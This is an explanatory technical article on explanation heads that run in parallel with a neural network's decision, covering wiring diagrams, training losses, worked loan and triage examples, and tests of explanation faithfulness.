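# Explanation heads that run in parallel with a model's decision

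## Where an explanation sits relative to the decision

An explanation head is a part of a neural network that produces an explanation of the network's output. The output is what people act on, such as a diagnosis, a steering command or a verdict on a loan application. The explanation can be a sentence, a list of named features or a highlighted region of an image. Researchers add explanation heads so that users and auditors can see a reason next to each result, and they often train them on reasons that people have written.

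In many designs, the system computes the decision and the explanation in parallel from the same input, and it doesn't use the explanation to compute the decision. If the explanation were deleted or replaced with its opposite, the system would still make the same decision. The explanation might correctly describe how the system reached the decision, or it might fluently describe a process other than the one that produced it.

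### Trunk, heads and the decision pathway

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Networks that perform several tasks often use the same early layers for all of them. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the traditional template in computer vision as a shared trunk followed by a separate output branch for each task. The trunk extracts features from the raw input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and each branch, or head, turns those features into one kind of output. *ATE-SG* (2023), a paper on training such networks, defines the branches as blocks that attach to the trunk's last layer and decode its output independently of one another.

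The decision pathway is the chain of computations that leads from the input to the output someone acts on. In a network with one decision head and one explanation head, the pathway normally runs through the trunk and the decision head but not the explanation head.

A shared trunk does not guarantee that the explanation and decision branches run in parallel. The same survey describes Multi-task Network Cascades, which append the output of each branch to the input of the next. An explanation branch placed early in such a cascade would feed into the decision. Determining where an explanation sits therefore requires tracing the inputs to each branch.

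### Four wirings

Here x is the input, y is the decision and e is the explanation, and an arrow from one to another means that the first is used to compute the second. Four graphs cover most of the systems in the literature.

| Wiring | Graph | Can changing e alone change y? |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | x → e → y | Yes |
| Parallel | e ← x → y | No |
| Downstream | x → y → e | No |
| Upstream with a bypass | x → e → y, and also x → y | Possibly |

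*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of an explanation that comes before the decision. The network first predicts human-named concepts in a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs, and then computes the severity of arthritis only from those predictions.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the other three from one pretrained language model, T5, for two tasks: answering commonsense questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In their parallel version, a single network learned both to answer and to explain, with a one-word prefix on the input to select between them, and it generated the explanation from the input alone. The downstream version was the same except that the explanation generator also received the model's answer. For the bypass version, they trained one network to write explanations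 and a second to answer using both the question and the explanation.

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for language processing, sorts published systems into predict-then-explain, explain-then-predict and jointly-predict-and-explain. Predict-then-explain is downstream wiring, and explain-then-predict, where the predictor receives only the explanation, is upstream wiring. The "joint" group includes predictors that receive both the input and the explanation, which is a bypass, and also models that generate everything in one stretch of text, so readers can't determine a system's wiring from that label alone.

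Most downstream explainers see the input as well as the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes the arrangement as two equations, with X for the prompt, Y for the decision and Z for the explanation:

Y = f(X, U_Y)
Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

The U terms stand for hidden factors, such as the model's tendencies and the randomness in how it picks words. The paper warns that a hidden bias can drive the decision while the explanation gives a respectable justification that omits the bias. A downstream explainer, unlike a parallel one, has access to the decision it must explain, so it can more easily avoid contradicting it. Avoiding contradiction is a much weaker achievement than describing how the decision came about.

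The bypass case needs the most care because the graph shows only which influences are possible. A language model that writes out reasoning before it answers has a bypass, since the question stays available while the model generates the answer. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced the written reasoning of GPT-4, a 2023 model, with random reasoning and measured how often the final answer was still right. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition, which is not a significant change. The architecture was the same in both tasks, but the answer depended heavily on the written reasoning in multiplication and hardly at all in addition. Fu and colleagues classify the structure for addition as a common cause, where the instruction influences the answer and the written reasoning does not. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT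 Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) introduced this classification and defines the common-cause type as one in which reasoning and answer have no causal connection and are independent of each other once the instruction is given. On addition, the model therefore behaves as if it produced the reasoning and the answer in parallel, although its design allows the reasoning to influence the answer.

### Why editing a parallel explanation changes nothing

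"Changing e alone" has an exact meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) represents a system as a set of equations, one for each quantity that depends on others. An intervention replaces a quantity's equation with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged, so it can affect only the quantities that depend on that one, directly or indirectly. In the entry's example of a gas grill, if someone forces the flame to low by some outside means, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays where the knob had set it.

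For a parallel explanation the equations are short. Let T be the trunk, D the decision head, E the explanation head and h the trunk's features:

h = T(x)
y = D(h)
e = E(h)

If we replace the third line with e = e\*, where e\* is any explanation at all, the decision is still y = D(T(x)) for every input, because it doesn't depend on e\*. This follows from the equations without an experiment, although an experiment can reveal that the diagram is wrong. Koh and colleagues make the same observation about networks that predict concepts as a side task.

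This argument applies only to a trained network with fixed weights. During training, errors in the explanation can change the shared trunk and, through it, the decision. The argument also covers only changes to e itself. Editing the features h may well change both outputs, because h lies on the decision pathway.

With a downstream explainer, the last line becomes e = E(h, y), and the decision is again unchanged. With a bypass, the second line becomes y = D(h, e), so e is an input to the decision, but D may have learned to give it no weight.

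### A loan model with two heads

In consumer credit, whether an explanation reflects the actual decision has legal consequences. A US lender that turns down an application must give the applicant its principal reasons, and those reasons must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

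Take an invented lender with a very small model. Each application contains two features, income and postcode, and each feature is either 0 (low income, or an unfavoured postcode) or 1 (high income, or a favoured postcode). The decision head computes

score = 0.2 × income + 0.8 × postcode

and approves the loan if the score is above 0.5. Income can move the score by only 0.2, from 0 to 0.2 or from 0.8 to 1.0, and neither step crosses the threshold. Postcode alone therefore decides.

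The lender also wants reasons, so it adds an explanation head and trains it on the reasons that human loan officers gave for past decisions. The officers talked about income, so the head learns to output "income is high" or "income is low", and readers will take this as the reason for an approval or a refusal. Suppose that income and postcode agree for 90% of applicants, split as follows.

| Income | Postcode | Score | Decision | Explanation | Share of applicants |
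|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Approve | Income is high | 45% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | Refuse | Income is low | 45% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | Refuse | Income is high | 5% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Approve | Income is low | 5% |

The explanation fits the decision in the first two rows, which cover 90% of cases, and contradicts it in the other 10%. An auditor who read a few dozen files would probably conclude that the lender decides on income, apart from occasional errors.

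The explanation does agree with the decision, because the two share a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates this pattern with a barometer. A drop in air pressure both lowers the mercury and brings on a storm, so a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Once the air pressure is known, the barometer adds nothing to the forecast. Philosophers say the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

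In the loan model, the application corresponds to the air pressure. Among applicants whose explanation reads "income is high", the lender approves 90% (45 out of every 50). If an engineer overwrites the explanation to read "income is high" for everybody, the lender still approves 50% of applicants, as it did before the edit. The first figure comes from observing the explanation and the second from setting it, and they differ only because the application causes both the explanation and the decision. The first figure also depends on who applies. In a city where income and postcode were unrelated, and each was high for half the applicants, the same model's explanation would match its decision only half the time.

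### Plausible and faithful

Part of the problem is that the loan officers' reasons are good. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers had often treated as one. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the lender's set-up, an added component learns from human-supplied explanations to generate text about the model's decision. They write that plausibility dominates in such a case and that nothing guarantees faithfulness.

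Lyu and colleagues show how much faithfulness and plausibility can differ. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no one would find it convincing. People would find an explanation perfectly plausible if it were copied from what humans say about their own choices, even though it would have nothing to do with the model.

Being true about the subject matter does not make an explanation faithful either. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts a definition from the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that distinguishes an accurate description of how the model decides from a correct argument for the right answer. High income may be an excellent reason to grant a loan, but it is still a false account of how this lender's model decides, even in the 90% of cases where it matches the outcome.

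Asking people to rate the explanations will not reveal the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility, since people who could already tell whether it was faithful would not need it. Comparing the explanations with human-written ones has the same defect. Hase and colleagues point out that when the correct answer is A and the model predicts B, an explanation that supports A will score higher on such a comparison, even though it contradicts the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes the reason is the model's own. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

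Faithfulness is less settled than its short definition suggests. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to choices the definition leaves open, including what exactly the explanation claims about the model. In the loan model, for example, income moves the score by 0.2 but never changes the decision, so whether "income matters" is true depends on which of the two the explanation describes. Jacovi and Goldberg want to stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question and ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

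### Description and dependence

Even with a fixed measure, "faithful" can mean two things, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) call explanatory and causal faithfulness in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision-making process. For causal faithfulness, the decision must also depend on the explanation, and they note that this requires the system to at least generate the explanation before it makes the decision.

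As the equations showed, a parallel explanation always fails the requirement of dependence. An upstream explanation can meet it and still describe the decision badly. Suppose the lender rewires its model so that the explanation head writes "income is high" whenever the postcode is favoured, and the decision head receives only that phrase. Editing the phrase would now change the decision, but the phrase cites income when the postcode drove the decision. Siegel and colleagues warn of this kind of problem, noting that models may use words differently from people, through gradual drift or because training pressure favours a hidden code. Lyu and colleagues raise a related doubt about systems advertised as "faithful by construction" because the predictor receives only an extract from the input. The predictor may be responding to something as superficial as the number of words in the extract.

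An explanation can also be accurate without influencing the decision, and this is the case that matters for parallel heads. If the lender retrained its explanation head to report postcode, the head would name the deciding feature for every applicant, but overwriting its output would still change no decision. *CAuSE* (2025) attempts something like this for classifiers that take several kinds of input. Its separate explainer learns to reproduce the classifier's decisions from the same internal representation, and further training makes the two respond alike when someone alters their internal units. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, regardless of how the explanation is wired to the decision. It reports that language models' explanations of their own answers do help.

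A parallel head's explanation of the decision can therefore be correct, but the head's position in the network does nothing to make it correct. Whether the lender's head gives income or postcode as the reason depends on the examples and objective used to train it.

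## How an explanation branch is trained and what it learns

An explanation head learns from examples. Each example pairs an input with the correct decision and a target explanation, which may come from a person, a larger model or a measurement. Training measures the network's error on the decision and its error on the explanation, and adds them into one joint loss:

L = L_task + λ · L_expl

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the explanation error counts. Some papers write the loss as αL_task + (1 − α)L_expl, which is equivalent up to scale, with λ = (1 − α)/α. Hase and colleagues tuned α for accuracy on the decision task and got 0.5, which weights both errors equally.

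### One training step

In each training step, the trunk T turns the input into features h, and the decision head D and the explanation head E each compute an output from h. The loss measures how far the two outputs are from their targets. Backpropagation then computes the gradient for every weight, meaning how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and the training step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

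A weight moves only in response to errors that it helped to produce:

| Part | Ordinary training | Explanation gradient blocked at h |
|---|---|---|
| Decision head D | L_task | L_task |
| Explanation head E | λ · L_expl | λ · L_expl |
| Trunk T | L_task + λ · L_expl | L_task |

In a common variant, described in the right-hand column, developers insert a stop-gradient operator between the trunk and the explanation head. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) defines this operator as leaving a value unchanged on the forward pass but setting its derivative to zero. The explanation head still reads h, but gradients from its loss no longer reach the trunk through h. The operator blocks only this path, so the explanation loss can still change the trunk if the head and trunk share weights elsewhere.

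Barratt (2017), in *InterpNET*, used this variant to explain a classifier of bird species. He trained the classifier until it stopped improving, then trained a text generator on its internal activations and output probabilities, blocking the gradient so that training the generator would not reduce the classifier's accuracy. The generated sentences scored 37.9 on METEOR, a measure of similarity to human-written text, compared with 32.2 for a generator that saw only the image features. The target sentences were people's descriptions of the birds, so the higher score shows only that the activations help to predict what people write, although Barratt took it as evidence that the activations contain a representation of the classifier's reasoning. Blocking the gradient prevents the explanation head's training from affecting the decision, but it does not make the explanation more faithful.

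### What the best explanation head outputs

Suppose that people who see input x write explanation e with probability p(e | x), and that the head assigns it probability q(e | x). Cross-entropy, the standard loss for text, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the target. Its average over everything people might have written is

L_expl(x) = −Σ p(e | x) log q(e | x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

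where the sum runs over all possible explanations. H(p) measures how much people's explanations vary, and the head cannot change it. KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the head's probabilities are from people's, and it is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when q(e | x) = p(e | x).

That solution includes neither the decision y nor the decision head D. The best possible explanation head predicts what a person would write about the input, and it would be the same if D were replaced by a head that always gave the opposite answer. In practice, the explanation head receives h rather than x, so the best it can do is p(e | h), an average over all inputs that the trunk turns into the same features. The trunk therefore limits which explanations the head can distinguish, but the solution still does not depend on D.

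People usually write explanations for the correct answer, so a well-trained head gives reasons for that answer even when the classifier makes a mistake. An imperfect head may make the same mistake as the classifier because both rely on the same trunk, but the loss doesn't reward it for doing so.

In an invented example, a medical helpline's model reads a note about an infant gasping for air. Nine nurses in ten would write "breathing difficulty needs emergency care", and one would write "symptoms are mild enough to wait". The classifier gives emergency care a probability of 0.3 and waiting 0.7, so it recommends waiting. An explanation head's expected loss on this note is −0.9 ln q₁ − 0.1 ln q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities the head gives to the two sentences.

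| Explanation head | q₁ (breathing difficulty) | q₂ (mild symptoms) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the nurses | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Matches the classifier's probabilities | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| Nearly always supports the decision | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.15 |

The head that supports the decision has the highest loss, so training moves the head away from doing so. The finished system would advise the parents to wait and tell them that breathing difficulty needs emergency care.

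*Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case much like this one, from a model trained on notes from a Canadian nurse helpline. The correct recommendation for a gasping infant was to go to the emergency department at once. The model generated an explanation that the infant needed immediate evaluation, but its recommendation was to see a doctor within 24 hours.

Hase and colleagues measured the effect across a whole dataset. They trained a second model, a simulator, to predict the first model's answers, and scored explanations by how many percentage points they added to the simulator's accuracy. The score gives equal weight to explanations that give the answer away and those that don't. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, explanations from the parallel version scored −15.83, meaning they made the model harder to predict. Explanations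 from a version that also received the model's answer scored 4.34. The two versions had almost equal BLEU scores, 19.54 and 19.41, which measure how many phrases the explanations share with human-written ones.

The derivation also holds when people don't write the targets. Hasan and colleagues compared nurses' reasons, the same reasons tidied up by a language model, and reasons a language model wrote after seeing the note and the recommendation. Their method's decisions were about equally good with all three. *ConceptCoder* (Rahman, Tong and Le, 2026) used a program-analysis tool to label lines of code with concepts such as "memory allocation". *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) computed its targets from a separately trained classifier. In each case the head learns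 to reproduce a source other than the network being trained.

### Giving the head the predicted label

The simplest way to stop an explanation from contradicting the decision is to give the decision to the explanation head, which makes the explanation downstream of the decision instead of parallel to it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the usual method, in which the head receives the correct label during training and the model's predicted label afterwards. With the label as an input, the best head outputs p(e | x, y), the distribution of explanations people write for x when the answer is y.

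Such a head can justify any answer. *NILE* (2020) deliberately generates a separate explanation for every possible label on the same input. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) shows one explainer producing a reason for the true label and another reason for the model's mistaken label. The classifier's computation was the same in both cases, so at least one reason cannot describe it. In the loan model, a head that received "refuse" would pick from the reasons officers gave for refusals, and it would never name postcode because no officer did.

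This recipe also trains the head only on correct labels, though in use it must also explain wrong ones. Hasan and colleagues gradually replaced the correct labels with the model's own predictions, up to 90% of the time. Their largest model scored 4.43 out of 5 when a language model rated whether explanations justified the recommendations, compared with 4.13 and 4.19 for two versions of an earlier method whose explanations don't depend on the predicted label. Some of that gain may come from better recommendations, because an explanation for the correct answer is more likely to fit a correct recommendation. Even when the supplied label was wrong, the target explanation still gave reasons for the correct answer, which teaches the head to ignore the wrong labels it needs to learn to explain.

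### Using measurements of the model as targets

If the training targets describe how the model decides, the head that fits them best will too. In the lender's case, an engineer could change each feature of an application in turn and rerun the decision. A head trained on the results would learn to name postcode as a factor in the decision.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with language models. They removed parts of the input, replaced internal activations, and recorded how the output changed. They also collected descriptions of what individual internal features respond to. They then trained explainer models to predict these results, using the same cross-entropy loss as before. p(e | x) now refers to the model because the training targets describe it.

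Li and colleagues also found that models explain their own activations better than most other models can. On a kind of activation absent from training, Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own activations scored 49.7 out of 100, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 33.8 when describing them. A close relative, Llama-3-8B, scored 49.3, so similarity to the explained model seems to matter more than being the same model. They kept the explained model fixed and trained a separate copy to explain it, so the explanations describe the original model rather than the copy that produces them.

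This remedy is only as good as the measurement. In the loan model, testing whether income changes the decision would give a different target from testing whether it changes the score, and the head will reproduce whichever target the developer chose.

### Penalising disagreement

Developers can also keep human explanations as targets and add a third loss term that grows when the explanation and the decision don't match. Hase and colleagues built this term from their simulator. They trained the explanations to help the simulator predict the model's answer, and penalised explanations that gave the answer away on their own. The parallel version's score rose from −15.83 to −10.08, but it was still negative, which means the explanations hurt the simulator's predictions more than they helped. BLEU fell from 19.54 to 16.74, as expected when a head has to balance resembling human text against matching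 the model.

*The Explanation Game* (2020) jointly trains an explainer, which picks words from the input, and a "layperson" model, which must recover the classifier's decision from those words. Joint training could produce a private code in which "the" stands for one answer and "of" for another, so the method bars such common words. It also hides the classifier's decision from the explainer for part of the training.

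Perfect agreement between explanations and decisions would not show what caused the decisions. The lender's explanation head could satisfy the penalty by outputting "income is low" for every refusal and "income is high" for every approval, even if the decisions depended on postcode. If the penalty's gradient reaches the decision head, training can also remove a disagreement by changing the decision to match the explanation, instead of correcting the explanation.

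### Influence through training

Training a model to explain can affect all its later decisions through the λ · L_expl term in the trunk's row of the table, although the explanations it produces don't affect those decisions.

Suppose that, in a restricted version of the loan model, the correct decisions follow postcode exactly, the target explanations follow income, and the trunk can pass on only one number, h = a × income + b × postcode, with a and b both positive. Each head applies a single cut-off to h. The decision head can be right for everyone only if b is larger than a, and the explanation head only if a is larger than b. A head whose condition is not met gets at least 5% of applicants wrong. If all errors carry the same penalty before weighting and λ is above 1, the total loss is lower when the trunk favours the explanation. At least 5% of decisions then change, and deleting the explanation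 head afterwards would not change them back.

Developers often want this influence because it can make decisions more accurate. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh, Li and colleagues had PaLM, a large language model, write answers and rationales, and used the rationales to train much smaller T5 models. A short prefix determined whether the small model produced a label or a rationale. Compared with training on labels alone, this raised accuracy from 43.58% to 49.58% on a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 62.63% to 65.50% on arithmetic word problems, and by about one point on two other datasets. The small model wrote no rationale before answering, so the gains must have come through its weights.

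Later results are more mixed. On the nurse helpline data, Hasan and colleagues found that Hsieh's method lowered a mid-sized T5 model's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 57.10 to 54.53 or less. Their own method, which trains on rationales alone before adding the decision task, raised it to 59.92. Hase and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy from any of their four designs. Rahman and colleagues tried both a parallel concept head and one that feeds the decision. The parallel head worked better for predicting which branch a program will take, while the head that feeds the decision worked better for finding security flaws.

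The benefit often disappears when the model must write its rationale and answer as a single text. Hsieh and colleagues also tested this arrangement, and accuracy on the difficult sentence test was 43.50%, no better than with labels alone. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), models that wrote a rationale before estimating dementia risk ranked patients much less accurately than models that gave only the estimate. Their average score was about 0.60, compared with 0.734 for the estimate-only models, where 0.5 is chance. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) reports a drop of at least ten points in detecting harmful images and text on its main dataset. In these designs the rationale can feed into the decision, so a poor one can do harm when the model is used as well as during training.

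In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that explanation training alone can change decisions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to state how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. The targets came from testing the model before this training. When no training loss was applied to the answers themselves, the model kept its original answers both with and without the hint on only about 54% of questions. Adding a penalty for changed answers raised that figure to about 86%.

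This drift is a problem for targets measured from the model, because training then changes the model they describe. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations could still match the model's current behaviour. With the penalty, the model gave the explanation that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time when the old and new behaviour called for different ones. Altering its internal activations also tended to shift the answer and the explanation together, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. In another experiment, the explanations tracked current behaviour only when at least 70% of the targets were still correct, although tests with different learning rates did not fully fit that account.

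## Tests of whether the decision depends on the explanation

How a developer trains an explanation head suggests how well it will describe the decision, but confirming this requires testing the finished system. Most published tests follow one of six procedures. Two of them, tracing the wiring and editing the explanation, provide evidence about whether the decision depends on the explanation. The other four measure how well the explanation describes the decision. Papers call all of these results "faithfulness", so a score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which procedure produced it.

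### Tracing the computation graph

The easiest test needs no data. An auditor draws a graph of the connections between the system's components and looks for a directed path from the explanation e to the decision y. The decision can depend on the explanation only if such a path exists, though a path does not guarantee that it does.

The auditor has to trace the system as deployed. Deep-learning software can compute the derivative of the decision y with respect to the explanation e, but a missing derivative does not prove that no path exists. A system that writes its explanation in words chooses them one at a time and may feed them back in as new input, and ordinary derivatives do not pass through that choice. A path can also run outside the network. If a driving system adds each explanation to the input for the next moment, the explanation cannot affect the current steering command but may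 affect the following one.

When one language model produces both the decision and the self-report in a single conversation, whichever comes second can draw on the first. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) prevents this by asking for them in separate context windows. As with parallel heads, neither output can then draw on the other, so any agreement between them must come from the model's weights and whatever the two prompts share.

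### Editing the explanation

Where a path exists, the direct test is to replace the explanation and see what happens to the decision. The tester runs the system on an input x, swaps the explanation e for an explanation e\* with a different meaning, holds everything else fixed, and recomputes the decision. The tester then does the same with e′, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning of e. If d measures the difference between two outputs, then

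effect = average d[y(x, e\*), y(x, e)] − average d[y(x, e′), y(x, e)]

The subtraction is needed because models that read text often react to wording. Suppose changing "income is low" to "income is high" alters 12% of a model's decisions, but changing it to "earnings are low" alters 10%. Meaning then accounts for about two percentage points. For a fair comparison, the paraphrase should change roughly as many words as the edit does. The software also needs to recompute the decision without reusing internal activations from the original explanation, because they would let the old text influence the decision after the edit.

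*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, lists an "Explanation Randomization Check" for explanations built into the predictive model. Researchers have run similar tests on driving models by editing their written reasoning.

A positive effect shows that the decision depends on the explanation's meaning, at least for the inputs and edits tried. In the loan model, where the explanation head has no path to the decision, reversing every explanation changes 0% of decisions and moves no score. A zero is harder to interpret when there is a path. Suppose the lender adds a bypass design in which the decision head reads both the explanation and the postcode:

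score = 0.3 × explanation + 0.7 × postcode

The explanation counts as 1 if it reads "income is high" and 0 if it reads "income is low", and the threshold is still 0.5.

| Explanation | Postcode | Score | Decision | Score with explanation reversed | Decision with explanation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Approve | 0.7 | Approve |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | Refuse | 0.3 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Refuse | 0.0 | Refuse |
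| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | Approve | 1.0 | Approve |

Every score moves by 0.3, but no decision changes. A tester who counts changed decisions gets 0%, the same as with the parallel head, although this model does use the explanation. If the lender later raised the threshold to 0.8, reversing the explanation would change the decision for the half of applicants who have a favoured postcode.

So testers should measure scores or probabilities as well as decisions. A common choice is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before the edit, P, and after it, Q:

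TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

where the sum runs over the possible outputs k. If the loan score is read as the probability of approval, reversing the explanation gives a TVD of 0.3 and reversing the postcode gives 0.7.

### Editing the input

A tester can instead change the input and see whether the decision and the explanation change together. In the original loan model, the explanation fits the decision for 90% of applicants, but the two depend on different inputs. Switching an applicant's postcode always changes the decision and leaves the explanation the same, while switching income always changes only the explanation.

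Free-text explanations need a finer criterion because their wording can change for many reasons. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the counterfactual test, which inserts a word that changes the prediction and then checks whether the new explanation mentions it. In one example, the model must judge whether a description of a man in a black suit supports the statement "A tall person in a suit". Changing "suit" to "blue suit" changed the prediction from "neutral" to "contradiction", but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention "blue".

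Let I be 1 if an insertion changes the predicted label and 0 otherwise, and let E be 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word. The score is the share of label-changing insertions that the explanation mentions:

CT = Σ E·I / Σ I

Atanasova and colleagues looked for such insertions by training a second model to propose them and by trying random adjectives and adverbs. They tested the four designs that Hase and colleagues had built. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the explanation left out the inserted word in 53% of label changes for the parallel design and 49% for the downstream one. The rates were 58% and 55% for the two designs whose predictor reads the explanation. On commonsense questions, the rates for all four designs were between 82% and 88%. No design was consistently best across the datasets.

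In this test, letting the predictor read the explanation did not make the explanation a better description. The test cannot show whether the wiring affects how much the decision depends on the explanation, because it never changes the explanation. Atanasova and colleagues also stress that the percentages do not estimate how often explanations are unfaithful overall, since they cover only the insertions that the search found.

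Siegel and colleagues identified two faults in the score. An explainer that repeats the whole input will mention every inserted word and get full marks. And the test counts a shift from 49% to 51% that tips the prediction, but ignores a shift from 1% to 49% that doesn't. Their correlational counterfactual test uses all the insertions, including those that change little, and computes

CCT = correlation between E and TVD

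which is positive only if explanations mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones. When the model read that "four joyous horses" were pulling a carriage, instead of "four horses", its answer to whether the horses were scrawny moved from neutral to contradiction, with a TVD of 0.70, and its explanation cited their joy. Describing a man as "deliriously resting" in a stream moved another answer by 0.01, and the explanation left the word out. Both cases raise the correlation.

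The same explanations can do well on one score and badly on the other. With Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023, explanations written after the answer missed only 24.1% of the words that changed the label on a set of commonsense questions, the best result of three datasets, but the correlation was 0.083, the worst of the three. These explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned the important words along with many unimportant ones.

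In a follow-up, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) proved that a model can score perfectly on the original test even when mentions and impact are statistically independent, and that the correlational score cannot rise above zero in that case. They also found that their own correlational measure drops too sharply for needless mentions when influential words are rare. Few random insertions change a prediction, and on one dataset only 1.4% changed that of Qwen 2.5 72B, a 2024 model. If an explainer mentions 80% of the words that change the label and 20% of those that don't, the correlation between mentions and label changes is 0.60 when the two kinds of word are equally common. It falls to 0.15 when there is one label-changing word for every hundred others, though the explainer is no worse. To fix this, they proposed F-AUROC, for which they ask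 the model for explanations of several lengths, plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential ones, and take the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means the mentions carry no information, and 1 is perfect.

On the loan model, with equal numbers of income and postcode edits, the correlation is −1 because the explanation always cites the factor that doesn't affect the decision. If the lender retrained the head to report postcode, the correlation would be +1, even though the architecture would be the same.

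*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) questions whether tests like these measure faithfulness at all, since they only compare the model's outputs with each other, without examining its internals. Siegel and colleagues reply that if an edit to the input changes the prediction, it reveals something true about how the model decides, and it is fair to ask whether the explanation reflects it. That seems right, although such edits show which inputs matter without showing what the model does with them.

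### Removing or keeping the highlighted input

Some explanations highlight part of the input, such as a few words or a region of an image. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for such explanations, defined two scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction on the full input, and let r be the highlighted part:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
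sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model loses confidence when the highlighted part is removed. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means the highlighted part alone supports nearly the same confidence. When a method gives every word a score instead of picking a set, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They repeat the calculation with random scores as a baseline, which is essential because deleting half of a text usually hurts a prediction, whichever half is deleted.

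Highlights on reports of medical trials showed a clear gap between plausibility and faithfulness. Attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a network's internal summary, matched human highlights far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). Yet removing the words highlighted by attention made essentially no difference to the classifier's output (comprehensiveness was −0.002, against −0.001 for random highlights). The classifier performed poorly on this task, so the comparison is less informative than it would be with a good classifier.

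Atanasova and colleagues adapted sufficiency to free text by building a new input from the reasons in the explanation. For a task of picking which of two sentences violates common sense, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation and checked whether the model still made the same choice. The choice changed in 36.9% of cases for the parallel design and 22.7% for a design whose predictor reads the explanation. On a separate sentence-pair task, the parallel design changed its answer less often than the other design (7.7% versus 9.7%), but they could build a new input for fewer than half of the examples.

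Most models cannot accept a missing input, so to compute the output "without r" the tester has to replace r with another value. In the loan model the natural choice is 0. For an applicant with high income and a favoured postcode, highlighting income gives a comprehensiveness of 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.8, while highlighting postcode gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the scores correctly favour postcode. But for an applicant with low income and an unfavoured postcode, both features are already 0, so replacing either one with 0 changes nothing. Both scores are then 0 whichever feature the explanation highlights, which is the worst possible comprehensiveness and an ideal sufficiency.

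### Helping an observer predict the model

Simulatability tests measure how much an explanation helps an observer, usually another language model, to predict the output:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

The simulator score of Hase and colleagues is a test of this kind, with a correction for explanations that simply state the answer. They call an explanation "leaking" if the observer can predict the output from it alone, and compute

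LAS = ½ (gain for leaking + gain for non-leaking)

The correction made a great difference for their parallel design. The observer predicted the model correctly on 93.72% of sentence pairs when given the explanations, but the LAS was −15.83. The score was negative because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer. People's own explanations on this task give the answer away about 97% of the time, so half of the score may depend on a small minority of cases.

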